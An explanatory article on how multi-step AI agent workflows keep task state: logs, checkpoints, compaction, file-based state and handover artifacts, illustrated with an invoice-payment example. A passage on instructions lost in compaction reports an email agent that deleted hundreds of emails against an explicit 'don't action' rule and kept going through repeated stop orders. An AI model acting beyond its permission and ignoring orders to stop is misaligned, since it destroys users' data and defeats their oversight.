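# Durable state and explicit intermediate artifacts in multi-step AI workflows

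## How a multi-step AI workflow keeps and loses its state

A multi-step AI workflow is a task that software carries out in a series of steps, with a language model doing part of the work. A step is one unit of that work, usually a call to the model or a tool, with a defined input and output. A tool is an outside function the model can request, such as a database search, a file change or a bank transfer. People use these workflows to write software, compile research and process business documents, and some run for days. Later steps need the results of earlier ones, but the model does not store those results. Other software has to keep them as durable state, which is information about the task that remains available after the model call, the session and the running program end.

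Suppose a company uses a multi-step AI workflow to pay 50 supplier invoices. The workflow reads each invoice, matches it to a purchase order, proposes a payment, obtains a manager's approval, pays, and notifies the supplier. With six steps per invoice, that makes 300 steps in all. Invoice 17 is for 4,800 euros. If the record of its payment disappears, the workflow may pay it again, for a total of 9,600 euros. If the workflow wrongly lists the invoice as paid, the supplier gets nothing.

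### What a model keeps between calls

A language model keeps nothing about a task from one call to the next. It retains what it learned in training, but it sees the details of invoice 17 only if they are in its input. According to *Using the Messages API*, Anthropic's guide for developers using its Claude models, the interface is stateless by default, so the developer's program sends the whole conversation again with every request. That conversation can include earlier replies attributed to Claude that the developer wrote.

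OpenAI likewise describes each text request to its models as independent and stateless. Both companies can store the conversation on their servers so that the developer doesn't have to resend it. OpenAI keeps a response for 30 days by default, and longer if the developer attaches it to a stored conversation, but it still bills for the earlier text as input on every call. Anthropic's version, a beta feature named message threads, expires five minutes after the last request, which is far too soon for an invoice that waits two days for a manager.

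The harness is the ordinary program around the model that builds each input, runs the model's tool calls and determines what happens next. In *Code as Agent Harness*, a survey of such systems, Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026) credit the harness with turning a stateless model into a working agent, partly because it supplies persistent state. In another survey, *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) define an agent as a model plus a harness and divide the harness into six parts. These select what the model sees of its surroundings, manage its context, run the control loop, carry out actions, store state and artifacts, and check the run.

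Guo and colleagues also separate a proposed action from an executed one, which is important for record-keeping. When the workflow pays invoice 17, the model only generates text requesting a transfer of 4,800 euros to a certain account. The harness checks the request, sends it to the bank and receives the bank's answer. Only the harness handles both the request and the answer, so a reliable record of the payment has to come from the harness rather than from text the model later generates saying that the payment went through.

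### Context loss and process loss

A workflow can lose its state in two ways. Information can drop out of the model's input while the run continues, or the program running the workflow can stop.

Context loss occurs because a model can take only a limited amount of text into account in one call. Developers measure this limit, the context window, in tokens, which are word fragments. Anthropic's *Context windows* gives a limit of 1 million tokens for the company's newer models and 200,000 for the others. Instructions, messages, images, tool descriptions, tool results and the answer being generated all count toward the limit. The interface returns an error if the input alone is too long, and an answer that reaches the limit breaks off.

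Suppose the company's workflow handles its invoices one after another in a single conversation, and each invoice adds 15,000 tokens of scans, order data and messages. A 200,000-token window fills up during the 14th invoice, before the workflow reaches invoice 17. All 50 invoices come to 750,000 tokens, which would fit into the larger window. But according to Anthropic's documentation, accuracy and recall fall as the token count grows, an effect engineers call context rot.

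When the context nears its limit, a harness can use compaction, which replaces earlier parts of the context with a shorter summary, or a context reset, which starts again with an empty context and a written handover. Either way, the model continues with less than the full history. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* warns that overly aggressive compaction can discard details that turn out to matter later. For example, a summary might read "invoices 1 to 16 paid, invoice 17 in progress" but leave out whether the manager had already approved or refused invoice 17.

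Process loss happens when the harness, which is itself a running program, stops and loses whatever it held only in the computer's working memory, regardless of the text's length. A crash, a restart, or a routine software update will cause this. A workflow that pauses over a weekend for an approval is more likely to be interrupted in one of these ways because it runs for longer. Temporal's *Durable AI*, a product page from a company that sells software for long-running workflows, lists multi-day approvals, crashes, and network timeouts as interruptions from which its customers' workflows resume.

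Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes process loss in the company's hosted service for long-running agents. The engineers first put the harness, the agent's working files and the session log into one container, an isolated software environment on a server. When a container failed, the session was lost. They then moved the log outside the container, so that a new harness could fetch it and continue from the last event. This is a vendor's account of its own product. It gives figures for speed (the median wait for the first token of a reply fell by roughly 60%) but none for how many interrupted sessions recover, so it is better evidence of the problem than of how well the fix works.

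Preventing one kind of loss does little to prevent the other. Even a large context window doesn't help after a crash if the conversation existed only in the harness's memory. A database that survives the crash doesn't help the model until the harness reads the relevant entry and puts it back into the input. A crash is also easier to notice than a bad summary, because the run stops and somebody will probably investigate. After a bad summary the run continues, and people may not notice the problem until a supplier complains.

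### Saving each result before the next step begins

To guard against both losses, many workflow designers have the harness save each step's result durably before it begins the next step. "Durably" means in a file or database outside the running process, with confirmation that the write succeeded.

The order of saving and acting matters because a crash can come between them. If the harness sends the payment for invoice 17 while the approval exists only in working memory, a crash at that moment can leave a payment with no approval on record. If the harness saves the approval first, a crash just after the save leaves an approved but unpaid invoice, and a new process can continue from there.

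| Step | What the harness saves for invoice 17 |
|---|---|
| 1. Read the invoice | Supplier, invoice number, bank account, amount (4,800 euros), link to the original file |
| 2. Match it to an order | Number of the purchase order, any differences between order and invoice |
| 3. Propose a payment | Payee, account, amount and planned date |
| 4. Obtain approval | The decision, who made it and when, and the version of the proposal that the person saw |
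| 5. Pay | The bank's reference for the transfer and its status |
| 6. Notify the supplier | The message and the time of sending |

The fifth row shows a gap, because the harness may crash after the bank carries out the transfer but before the harness saves the bank's reference. A payment is an external effect, a change outside the workflow, so restoring saved state will not undo it. A stricter version of the rule requires a record before the action as well as after it. *ESAA* (dos Santos Filho, 2026) presents an architecture for AI agents that write software, which adopts this version by recording an event before any irreversible effect. The order is not entirely consistent, since the paper's list of processing stages puts the writing of project files before the log entry. That order is less risky for files, which programmers can usually restore, than for the 4,800 euros, which the company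 may not get back.

Supporters of the rule expect more from it than recovery. Dos Santos Filho also claims that such a record lets people audit what an agent did and trace each change to a particular agent and task. A saved proposal also gives a manager something definite to approve, edit or reject before any money moves. A record that is good enough for one of these purposes can fall short for another. For example, the company needs to know only that step 4 is complete to restart the invoice workflow, but an auditor will want to know who approved what.

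### Logs, checkpoints and artifacts

One form of saved material is an event log, an append-only, ordered record of what happened in a run. The harness adds entries at the end and never alters old ones. For invoice 17, the log might contain "invoice read", "order matched", "payment proposed" and "payment approved", each with a time. Mistral's *Events*, the documentation for an AI company's workflow product, describes a log of this type, with an entry for every significant action from the workflow's start to its end. Such logs can be small. In one of dos Santos Filho's two trials, four AI agents worked for about 15 hours on a dashboard for a clinic, and the log of 86 events took up roughly 15 kilobytes. That figure excludes the documents and code that the agents produced, which usually take up most of the space.

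A checkpoint is a saved copy of the workflow's state at one moment, from which the workflow can resume. A very small one might read "Invoice 17: approved, not yet paid." It records where the work stands, but nobody can reconstruct the full series of events from it. With a complete log, software can calculate the current state by replaying the events in order, which is how ESAA produces its overview of open and finished tasks. Restarting from a checkpoint is faster because there is no history to replay.

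An intermediate artifact is a named output of one step, such as a plan, table, draft or test result, that the next step or a person can read. The payment proposal for invoice 17 is an artifact. A log entry that only notes that a proposal exists is of little use to the manager, who needs to see the payee, account and amount. In an experiment with long coding projects, Anthropic had one agent break a product description into a list of tasks. A second agent then built the features one at a time and left artifacts so that each new session could continue from the last.

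Many workflows combine these forms, and Guo and colleagues place them all in a single "state and artifact store". Their survey warns that long-running agents often fail even when they have stored plenty of information, because the harness kept the wrong information, could not find what it needed, or treated old information as current. For example, if the supplier corrects its purchase order after step 2, the match for invoice 17 is still saved but is now wrong.

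### User memory and reasoning text

Task state belongs to one piece of work, here the payment of 50 invoices. Long-term memory about a user holds facts that carry over from one task to the next, such as the manager's preference for short summaries. The same storage can hold both. For example, developers can use Anthropic's file-based memory tool to build up knowledge over time and to keep the state of a project. But a remembered preference can be vague or slightly out of date without much harm, while the approval of invoice 17 has to be exact. A note in long-term memory that the manager usually approves this supplier's invoices does not count as approval of that invoice.

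People may also confuse the model's reasoning text with task state. Many current models generate a long intermediate text before they answer, but the harness often can't save it in readable form. Anthropic's interface returns the reasoning field empty unless the caller requests a summary, and OpenAI's returns the reasoning in encrypted form by default. A harness can pass OpenAI's encrypted items back to the model in later calls, so they serve as state for the machine, but a manager or an auditor cannot read them. Anthropic's recent models keep older reasoning in the context by default, while the interface removes it from the history for many earlier models.

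If the workflow chose between two bank accounts for the supplier of invoice 17, the payment proposal should include the reason for the choice. The model's readable reasoning text would not fully replace this entry, because that text may not reflect how the model arrived at its output.

### Where the ideas come from

Most of this is older than language models. Databases have long used write-ahead logging. *Write-Ahead Logging (WAL)*, in the PostgreSQL database manual, gives the central principle that the system may change its data files only after it has logged the changes.

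Databases normally make changes in all-or-nothing units called transactions, but some work takes too long for a single transaction. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed in *SAGAS* to split such work into a sequence of smaller transactions, called a saga, with compensating transactions to amend the result if the sequence fails partway.

In event sourcing, the log is the primary record. A program stores every change of state as an immutable event and derives the current state from those events. Dos Santos Filho applied this pattern, which comes from conventional software, to AI agents.

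In durable execution, the software that runs the workflow (the runtime) also records its progress. Temporal says its system logs each step and, after a crash, rebuilds the workflow's state from the log (called replay) and continues from the point of failure.

In *The spectrum* (2022), Ought, a research group that worked on AI for reasoning, proposed that people should supervise the process by which a system reaches an answer as well as the outcome. For many long tasks, the outcome arrives too late to judge, or the system could learn to game the measure of success. Designers would therefore break a long task into short ones that each make sense on their own. The proposal is about building and training AI systems rather than storage, and a saved file does not by itself meet Ought's standard. Ought's cautionary example is MuZero, a game-playing program with a part that looks like a model of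 the world. Because training adjusted all the program's parts together to maximise the final reward, the intermediate values that pass between them need not mean anything a person could interpret.

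## Keeping task state outside the context window

A harness that saves every result still has to select what goes into the model's input before each step. The simplest method is to resend the whole conversation, which works until the conversation outgrows the context window. Another is to keep the task's state in files and build a short input from them each time. *InfiAgent* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that works this way and expresses the method in a few formulas.

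### Rebuilding the input at each step

The formulas start from an ordinary agent, whose input at step $t$, written $c_t$, contains everything that has happened so far. Each step adds an action and the observation that follows it:

$$c_{t+1} = (c_t,\ a_t,\ o_{t+1})$$

Here $a$ stands for an action, such as a tool call, and $o$ for an observation, such as a user's instruction or a tool's result. The input therefore grows with every step. InfiAgent instead treats the files in the agent's workspace, $F_t$, as the state of the task. An action can create, change or delete files, and $T$ stands for that effect:

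$$F_{t+1} = T(F_t, a_t)$$

Before each step, the harness builds the model's input from the files and the last $k$ actions:

$$c_t^{\text{bounded}} = g(F_t, a_{t-k}, \dots, a_{t-1})$$

The function $g$ is a fixed procedure, so the same files and actions always produce the same input. InfiAgent sets $k$ to 10. The files can grow throughout the task, but the input stays roughly the same length.

Limiting the actions to 10 isn't enough to guarantee this, because the part of the input that comes from the files also has to stay short, so $g$ can't paste in the whole workspace. InfiAgent therefore updates a plan and progress markers at regular intervals and refreshes the input from those. When the agent needs a fact from a long document, it calls a tool that runs a separate model on the document and returns only the answer.

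Suppose the company moves its invoice workflow to a model with a window of 1 million tokens. Because accuracy falls as the context grows, the company sets the harness to shorten the conversation at 595,000 tokens. At 15,000 tokens per invoice, the conversation reaches that limit partway through invoice 40, just after the manager has approved the payment. On the first morning, the manager also typed an instruction not to pay any supplier whose bank account had changed until the manager had phoned them. Invoice 43 comes from a supplier with a new account.

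If the workflow follows InfiAgent's method, invoice 40 is handled like any other because the conversation doesn't keep growing. The workspace holds a table with 50 rows (39 invoices paid, one approved, ten not started), a folder for each invoice, and a file of standing instructions. For the next step, the harness sends the model the row for invoice 40, the approved proposal, the standing instructions, and the last 10 actions. The model requests the transfer, and the harness writes the bank's reference into the table. Three invoices later, the input is about as long as before, and it still includes the manager's rule about changed accounts because the harness saved that rule to a file on the first morning.

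### What disappears when the window fills

A harness that relies on the conversation has to shorten it at invoice 40. It can truncate the conversation by deleting the oldest messages. This takes little compute and leaves the recent messages unchanged, but it also deletes the manager's instruction, which is among the oldest, unless the harness makes an exception for it.

Compaction can preserve facts from any part of the run, but the model writing the summary has to predict what later steps will need. In *Slipstream*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) studied how such predictions fail in web research and programming tasks, and found that about 90% of the failures were omissions. In one run, the agent was looking for a first name and had three candidates. The summary left out the correct one, and the agent never returned to it. In another, the agent had to remove calls to a function from one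 file but leave them in a second. The summary turned this into an instruction to remove the function everywhere, and the agent broke the program.

Neither run produced an error at the moment of compaction. The agent's later steps fit the faulty summary, so the fault can't be detected from those steps. To avoid this problem, Chen and colleagues let the agent continue on the full context while a second process writes the summary. They then compare the summary with what the agent did in the meantime and repair it where necessary. Success rates rose by 1.3 to 8.8 percentage points in all 12 configurations. They used fairly small models and compacted at 4,000 to 64,000 tokens, so their results are better evidence of how compaction goes wrong than of how often it does with the large models that companies use now.

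Anthropic turned to context resets because some models wrap up their work early as the context approaches its apparent limit, a tendency its engineers call "context anxiety". Compaction doesn't reliably stop this, since the same session continues with a shortened history. A reset does stop it, but makes the harness more complicated, uses extra tokens and takes time. It also works only if the handover contains enough for a new session to continue.

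| Treatment | What the model receives next | What disappears for good if the harness keeps no other copy |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | The most recent messages, word for word | Everything older, including the manager's instruction |
| Compaction | A summary, often with a few recent messages | Whatever the summary omits or distorts |
| Context reset | A handover document | Whatever the handover omits |
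| External state, read as needed | Selected files and recent actions | Whatever nobody wrote to a file, and old versions of files that the agent overwrote |

The condition in the last column matters because, if the harness also stores the full transcript, all four treatments change only what the model sees, and software can retrieve the rest. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends an append-only record from which the harness derives its summaries. If a summary turns out to be inadequate, the harness can write a new one from the record, which would be impossible if the summary had overwritten its source. A harness can therefore use compaction and external state together, compaction to shorten the input and files to preserve the task.

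A stored transcript helps only if the agent can open it. *The locked chat* (EshAlora, 2026) describes a role-playing game of more than 6,000 messages with Claude models. After each of several compactions, the app gave the model a note that the full conversation was available in a file. After a later compaction, the model tried two ways of looking up the older text and both failed, so the user had to retell the story. This is one pseudonymous user's account, and it relies partly on the model's description of what it could see.

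### Instructions that exist only in the conversation

Compaction is most likely to lose text like the manager's rule about changed bank accounts. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, gave a similar instruction to OpenClaw, an open-source agent she was using to sort her email. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent then archived and deleted hundreds of emails.

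Yue explained that the instruction had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the instruction got lost. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced her explanation on his blog and described her screenshots, which show her sending three stop orders within three minutes while the agent carries on. She finally ran to her computer and shut down the agent's processes.

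Her diagnosis is plausible but unconfirmed. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue had earlier deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, but wasn't sure she had found them all. When she later asked the agent whether it remembered her rule, it answered "Yes, I remember. And I violated it" (Hindustan Times, *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*). This is weak evidence that the rule had survived, because her question restated it. The loss of the original instruction also doesn't explain why the agent continued after new orders to stop. Only the summary OpenClaw wrote at the time could show whether it still included the rule.

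The remedy, storing the instruction in the agent's memory file, is clearer than the cause. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* points out that Yue gave the instruction only in the chat, whereas the contents of OpenClaw's memory file survive compaction. The agent wrote the rule into that file after the damage was done.

*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) reports a controlled test of how compaction affects "side constraints", its term for instructions about how to carry out a task that stay in force across messages. The test placed these constraints in chats, tool-use tasks and long research tasks, with 750 cases for each compaction condition. In the paper's opening example, compaction drops an instruction not to act without permission, and the agent deletes 10 emails. The paper proposes using a separate program to extract constraints from the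 conversation and store them apart from the summary.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that in real sessions between programmers and coding agents, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone six times more often than specifications of what to build. A likely reason is that the agent can recover a specification from the files it has already produced, whereas a prohibition leaves no traces there. In the invoice workflow, a summary at invoice 40 would probably retain the goal of paying 50 invoices, since the table and folders reflect it. But the rule about changed accounts has not affected any file, because none of the first 40 suppliers changed accounts.

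The harness should therefore copy standing instructions into a file when they arrive and include that file in every input. For a rule as definite as this one, the company could also have the harness itself compare each supplier's account with the previous one, a check that would work whatever the model's input contained.

### The 80-paper test

The manager's rule is one line of text, but the larger claim for external state is that it lets an agent complete long tasks it otherwise could not. Yu and colleagues tested this with a literature review. In each run, they gave the agent a list of 80 academic papers and told it to read each one, write a short summary and assign a relevance score. They measured coverage, the number of papers whose summary included at least one statement about the content beyond the title and publication details.

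They then removed the file state and gave the same models compressed versions of the long history instead.

| Model | Average coverage without file state (lowest to highest) | Average coverage with file state (lowest to highest) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 27.7 (11 to 77) | 80.0 (80 to 80) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 21.1 (20 to 25) | 80.0 (80 to 80) |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.2 (1 to 7) | 67.1 (15 to 80) |

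Yu and colleagues also ran two commercial coding tools with Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Claude Code averaged 29.1 papers and Cursor averaged 1.0. They acknowledge that a commercial tool may stop early to save time or money, so the version without file state is a fairer baseline. It keeps the model fixed and changes how the system stores its history.

The researchers often found that in failed runs the agent had stopped early, skipped papers, or merely restated titles. Stopping early and skipping papers are failures to keep track of a list, which a file showing the remaining items directly addresses. The test therefore resembles the invoice workflow, which also repeats the same work on many separate items. It gives less reason to expect such large gains in tasks without a natural checklist, such as finding the cause of a single bug.

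Coverage also doesn't measure quality. An agent that wrote 80 poor summaries would score 80, just as a workflow could process all 50 invoices and get some of the amounts wrong. Yu and colleagues measured quality in other tasks. On a benchmark of research reports, InfiAgent scored 41.45 using gpt-oss-20b, a respectable result for a small model, while the best system compared scored 52.44 with a much larger one. In a blind review, experts judged research papers written by an assistant built on InfiAgent to be good enough for standard academic conferences. The paper doesn't report results without file state for either measure, so neither shows what the files contributed.

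The result also calls for caution because Yu and colleagues built InfiAgent, chose the task, and designed the version that lost, and they don't say how many runs they averaged. Claude 4.5 Sonnet reached 77 papers in its best run without the files, and gpt-oss-20b reached only 15 in its worst run with them, so the files were neither strictly necessary nor sufficient. Still, the gaps were 50 papers or more with all three models, which is too large to attribute to chance alone. The test is good evidence that a file-based record helped these models finish a long list, but it doesn't show how well they did the work.

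Files can also preserve mistakes. Yu and colleagues warn that if an agent writes something false to the workspace and no check catches it, later steps will build on it. If the workflow misreads a supplier's account number at invoice 5 and saves it, the harness may supply the wrong number every time that supplier appears. The method also slows the work, because InfiAgent runs its steps one after another to keep the files consistent and so can't read several papers at once.

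### Reasoning that was never written down

A harness can save actions and tool results automatically, but the model also reaches conclusions in its reasoning text. For invoice 40, it might work out that two lines charge for the same delivery. If that conclusion appears only in the reasoning text and the harness deletes that text, the next step must find the duplicate again or miss it.

*When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) examined 265 moments in 31 tasks when a harness could compress the history. At 52 of these moments, a plan, constraint or conclusion existed only in the model's reasoning. In 67.31% of those cases, the agent later worked something out again, reasoned further or changed its plan. At the other 213 moments, when the agent had already recorded such conclusions in code, files or tool results, the figure was 36.15%.

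The outcome that the paper calls "future behavioral risk" measures extra work rather than failed tasks. The simple comparison may also be misleading, because a hard task is likely to produce both more unwritten conclusions and more replanning. To address this, Wang and colleagues also compared moments within the same task, and the difference shrank to 19.75 percentage points. The 95% interval ran from 1.00 to 37.05, so the true effect could be large or close to zero.

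Small experiments in the same paper help explain the pattern. In an office task that the researchers froze partway through, removing the latest piece of reasoning cut the agent's score from 0.87 to 0.76, while removing all but the latest piece left the score unchanged. Once the agent had written the relevant code to disk, clearing its reasoning didn't change the score either, although the agent then produced more than twice as much new reasoning. In another experiment, the researchers hid an error message the agent had already received. In all nine trials, the agent reran a command and got the same error.

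These results support writing down conclusions, but not keeping all of the reasoning. When Wang and colleagues deleted all earlier reasoning on a set of 80 tasks, the average score rose from 62.7 to 71.8. Most of the gain came from security tasks, and scores on programming tasks hardly changed. The harness kept the agent's actions, tool calls and observations in every version. Old reasoning seems mostly dispensable when the record of actions and results is complete, except for any conclusions missing from that record. The company's harness could reasonably discard the reasoning about invoice 40 as long as the payment proposal mentions the duplicate charge.

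### Stored information that an agent does not use

Storing information doesn't guarantee that an agent will use it. In *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this with AppWorld, a set of simulated applications that agents operate through software commands. The applications keep their own data, so an agent that loses a result in compaction can usually request it again. If availability were all that mattered, compaction should do little more than make an agent repeat a few queries.

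With MiniMax-M3, a 2026 model, the agent solved 85.7% of tasks when it kept the full history. With a 4,096-token window, it solved 71.4% using the best existing summary prompt and 63.7% using truncation. The agent was also less consistent when it worked from summaries. Min and colleagues ran each task twice, and the share that the agent solved both times fell from 77.4% with the full history to 59.5% with summaries.

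To isolate the effect of the summary, researchers restored the applications to their state at 590 moments of compaction and let the agent continue from either the summary or the fuller history that preceded it. With the summary, the agent's first action was about 11 percentage points more likely to be one that the application rejected. From the second action on, the agent also repeated more of its earlier calls. In a related test with a context window of about 2,000 tokens, agents working from a summary stopped when the task was complete in 44.6% of samples, compared with 66.6% for agents with the full history.

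Min and colleagues couldn't fully separate three possible causes: the summary left out information, the summary misrepresented progress, or the model failed to use what the summary contained. Any of these could affect the invoice workflow. After a compaction at invoice 40, the model might ask the manager again for an approval that is still in its folder. That would only waste the manager's time, but if the model repeats the transfer, the supplier is paid twice.

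The size of these losses depends heavily on how well the summaries are written. Min and colleagues used the results of their restored runs to improve the summarization prompt, which raised MiniMax-M3 from 71.4% to 77.1%. With the improved prompt, Kimi-K2.7-Code reached 84.5%, slightly more than the 82.7% it achieved with its full history. The experiment's window of 4,096 tokens, which holds only a few pages of text, is also tiny by current standards, so compaction happens much more often than it would in a workflow with a large window.

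External memory has the same problem, because moving information out of the context can make an agent worse if it then fails to retrieve the right parts. Wang and colleagues compared several ways of managing context on 40 tasks, using the model DeepSeek V4 Flash. The agent averaged 67.5 when its history was left unchanged. With three methods from the literature that rely on external memory, it averaged 65.9, 44.2 and 33.7. With only 40 tasks, the smallest difference could be chance, but the other two probably aren't.

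The 80-paper test seems to show the opposite, possibly because the designs differ. InfiAgent's harness puts a snapshot of the workspace into every input, whereas the agent in AppWorld gets an earlier result back only when the model requests it. The tasks and models also differ, and none of these studies compares the two designs directly. For the invoice workflow, the cautious choice is for the harness to insert the current invoice's status and approval into every input, and for the model to request only bulky material, such as scans.

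### Whether better models remove the need

Some of the evidence for external state comes from models that have since been surpassed, and Anthropic's experience suggests that parts of the method may become unnecessary. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had such strong context anxiety that compaction alone wasn't enough, and the engineers considered resets essential. Claude Opus 4.5 largely lacked the problem, so the engineer responsible dropped the resets and ran each software project as one continuous session with automatic compaction. Anthropic concludes that every component of a harness encodes an assumption about what the model can't do, and that these assumptions go out of date as models improve.

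The most striking result in the 80-paper test, the gain from 27.7 to 80.0, came from Claude 4.5 Sonnet, in which Anthropic had found strong context anxiety. Stopping early was one of the common failures in the test. Part of the gain may therefore reflect a weakness that later models don't share, and repeating the test with current models might show a much smaller gain. However, Anthropic's report is an engineer's account of building applications and gives no figures for runs with and without resets.

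Newer measurements strengthen the objection. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* tested models with 1-million-token context windows and forced compaction at thresholds between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. The models' scores on long tasks barely changed.

The objection is persuasive for the parts of a harness that compensate for a model's weaknesses, such as context resets and perhaps InfiAgent's limit of 10 recent actions. A company should periodically test whether it still needs these parts, preferably by removing one at a time. When Anthropic's engineer first cut the harness back radically, performance dropped and it was hard to tell which of the missing parts had mattered.

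Durable state also protects against process loss, which a better model does not prevent. A restart erases the approval of invoice 40 if the harness never saved it, however well the model follows a long conversation. Anthropic's simplification kept this function, and its agents continued to pass work to one another through files after the engineer dropped the resets.

Standing instructions remain a problem even with the newest models. The same study that found almost no change in task scores also found that compaction dropped rules more often as a run went through more compactions. A benchmark score may not reflect this, because it mostly measures whether the agent built what the task asked for. With a strong model and a large window, the company could process all 50 invoices in one conversation, without InfiAgent's short inputs. It would still need the table of invoices, the saved approvals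 and the file with the manager's rule about changed accounts.

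## What an intermediate artifact must contain

An intermediate artifact is sufficient if a fresh worker who has only that artifact and the task can do the next step correctly. The worker may be a new model session, another model or a person. It can open files that the artifact links to, but it doesn't see the conversation that produced the artifact. Saving a file after every step doesn't guarantee sufficiency, because the file may lack what the next step needs. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares the sessions of a long-running agent to engineers who work in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the shift before. A sufficient artifact contains roughly the information that a good handover note would give such an engineer.

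In step 2 of the invoice workflow, the model matches invoice 17 to a purchase order. In step 3, it proposes a payee, an account, an amount and a date. A bad record of step 2 might read:

> Invoice 17 checked against the order. All fine except the payment terms. Will sort out later.

A new session can't tell from this which order the invoice belongs to, how the terms differ, or who will sort them out. It has to repeat the match or guess. A good record might read:

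> Invoice 17 (4,800 euros) matches purchase order 2231, revision 2, for 12 chairs at 400 euros each. The warehouse confirmed 12 chairs on 3 March. The payment term is 14 days on the invoice but 30 days on the order. Purchasing has not yet answered a question about this difference. Links: invoice scan, data from step 1, order, delivery note.

From this record, the new session can do step 3 correctly by proposing a payment of 4,800 euros to the supplier's account and leaving the date open until purchasing replies.

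The company can run this test on real invoices by giving a new session only the saved record, having it write the payment proposal, and comparing that proposal with one from the session that has the full history. If the two differ, the record was probably missing something. The comparison is much worse at finding false information. For example, if step 2 picked the wrong order, both sessions will propose the same wrong payment. The result also applies only to the next step.

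An engineer at DoorDash concluded that a team of agents had failed because no agent passed an artifact to the next. The engineer then gave each agent one narrow job and a finished artifact to work from. This is one person's diagnosis of one project, but it fits the invoice example, where step 3 is easy with the good record but requires guessing with the bad one.

### Six fields

We get a list of six fields by removing one piece of information at a time from the good record and asking what the next worker could then get wrong.

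| Field | Entry for the match of invoice 17 | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Order 2231, 12 chairs at 400 euros, 4,800 euros in total | The next worker repeats the match |
| Sources | Links to the scan, the order and the delivery note | Nobody can check the match without searching for the documents |
| Status | Matched, payment date on hold | A worker treats half-finished work as finished |
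| Open questions | 14 or 30 days to pay? Purchasing has to answer | A worker picks one without noticing that there was a choice |
| Acceptance test | Quantity, unit price and total agree in all three documents | "Matched" means whatever the last worker took it to mean |
| Version | First version of this record, based on revision 2 of the order | Nobody notices that the order has changed since |

The status is a claim, and the acceptance test is how to check it. A quiz in UT Austin lecture slides asks what to inspect first when a coding agent reports that a change is complete: the agent's closing sentence, the length of the session, the number of tool calls, or the changed code and its test output. Only the changed code and its test output let anyone check the agent's report.

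The version field needs an entry for the record and one for each document behind it. If someone corrects the record, the manager should be able to see which version they approved. If someone corrects the order, the harness should detect that the match is out of date.

### The feature list and the progress file

Anthropic's November 2025 harness spreads most of these fields across several files. It was a response to two failures in long programming projects. Agents tried to build a whole application at once and ran out of context with a feature half finished, so the agent in the next session had to guess what had happened. Later in a project, an agent starting a new session would see that much of the application existed and declare the job done.

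The first session in this harness has a special prompt and builds none of the features. It prepares four things for the sessions that follow:

- a setup script that starts the application
- a feature list in JSON, a structured text format that programs can read
- a progress file in which each session notes what it did
- a repository in git, a version control system that stores each saved state of the code

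The feature list for a copy of Anthropic's chat website had more than 200 entries. Each contained a description, the steps for verifying the feature in a browser, and a "passes" field that started as false.

In every later session, the agent reads the progress file and the git history, chooses the most important unfinished feature, starts the application, and tests whether the basics still work. It then builds and tests that one feature, changes "passes" to true, saves the code in git, and adds a note to the progress file.

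Under the prompt, these sessions may change only the "passes" values in the feature list. Anthropic chose JSON for the list because the model was less likely to improperly overwrite a JSON file than a file of ordinary formatted text. JSON only reduces that risk, but a harness could prevent such overwrites with a few lines of code that reject changes to anything except the "passes" values.

The feature list therefore holds the acceptance test and the status, and git holds the result and its version. The progress file holds open questions only if the session writes them down. Sources are barely recorded, probably because the next session can inspect and run the code itself. The payment proposal for invoice 17 does need its sources, because nobody can tell whether 4,800 euros is right without the invoice and the order.

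*How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)* (Prabaker and Wilson, 2026), a talk by two Anthropic employees, recommends a two-part handover. The first part is a timestamped log of what the agent tried, which bugs turned up, and whether each fix worked. The second is a current description of the project and its files. The log includes failed attempts, which a new session might otherwise repeat because a summary of the finished state would leave them out.

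Anthropic reports that performance improved greatly once agents tested features in a browser as a user would, but it gives no success rates. The browser tool couldn't show the agent the browser's own alert windows, so the agent couldn't fully test features that relied on them, and those features tended to have more bugs.

### Agreeing on the test before the work

In the November harness, the session that builds a feature also decides whether it passes. Anthropic separated these jobs in a harness it described in March 2026. A planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a product specification, a generator writes the software, and an evaluator operates the running software and grades it. The agents communicate through files. Each reads what another wrote and replies in the same file or a new one.

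The generator builds one feature per sprint. Before each sprint, it proposes what it will build and how to verify success. The evaluator challenges the proposal if the scope is too large or the tests are too weak, and the two exchange drafts until they agree on what Anthropic calls a sprint contract. Because they agree on the contract before the generator writes any code, it can't redefine success to fit what it built. After the sprint, the evaluator grades the work against several criteria, each with a minimum score, and the sprint fails if any score is below its minimum.

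The contract for a level editor in a video game-making program had 27 criteria. Such detail makes a failure easier to repair, because a broad criterion tends to produce a broad complaint. Prabaker and Wilson mention that, by using the program, the evaluator found a logical error affecting the delete key and a fault in how the server routed requests, which had passed the unit tests (small automated tests of separate pieces of code).

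Anthropic compared the harness with a single agent by giving both the same one-sentence request for a game-making program. The single agent's program looked plausible, but the game characters didn't respond to the keyboard. The harness produced a game the engineer could play, although a wall in one level was too high to jump over.

According to yx-yan's blog post about the experiment, *How Anthropic Builds AI Agents That Don't Fall Apart*, the single agent took 20 minutes and cost $9, while the harness took 6 hours and cost $200, over 20 times as much.

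This was a demonstration, not a controlled trial. Anthropic describes one run of each version, and the engineer who built the harness judged the results. The planner had expanded the request into 16 features, so the two runs weren't building the same product. The harness differed from the single agent in its planning, contracts, evaluator and amount of computation, so a single comparison can't show how much the contracts contributed. It is still reasonable to credit the evaluator with part of the difference, since it operated the game in every sprint and the single agent's most serious fault could be found with a few key presses.

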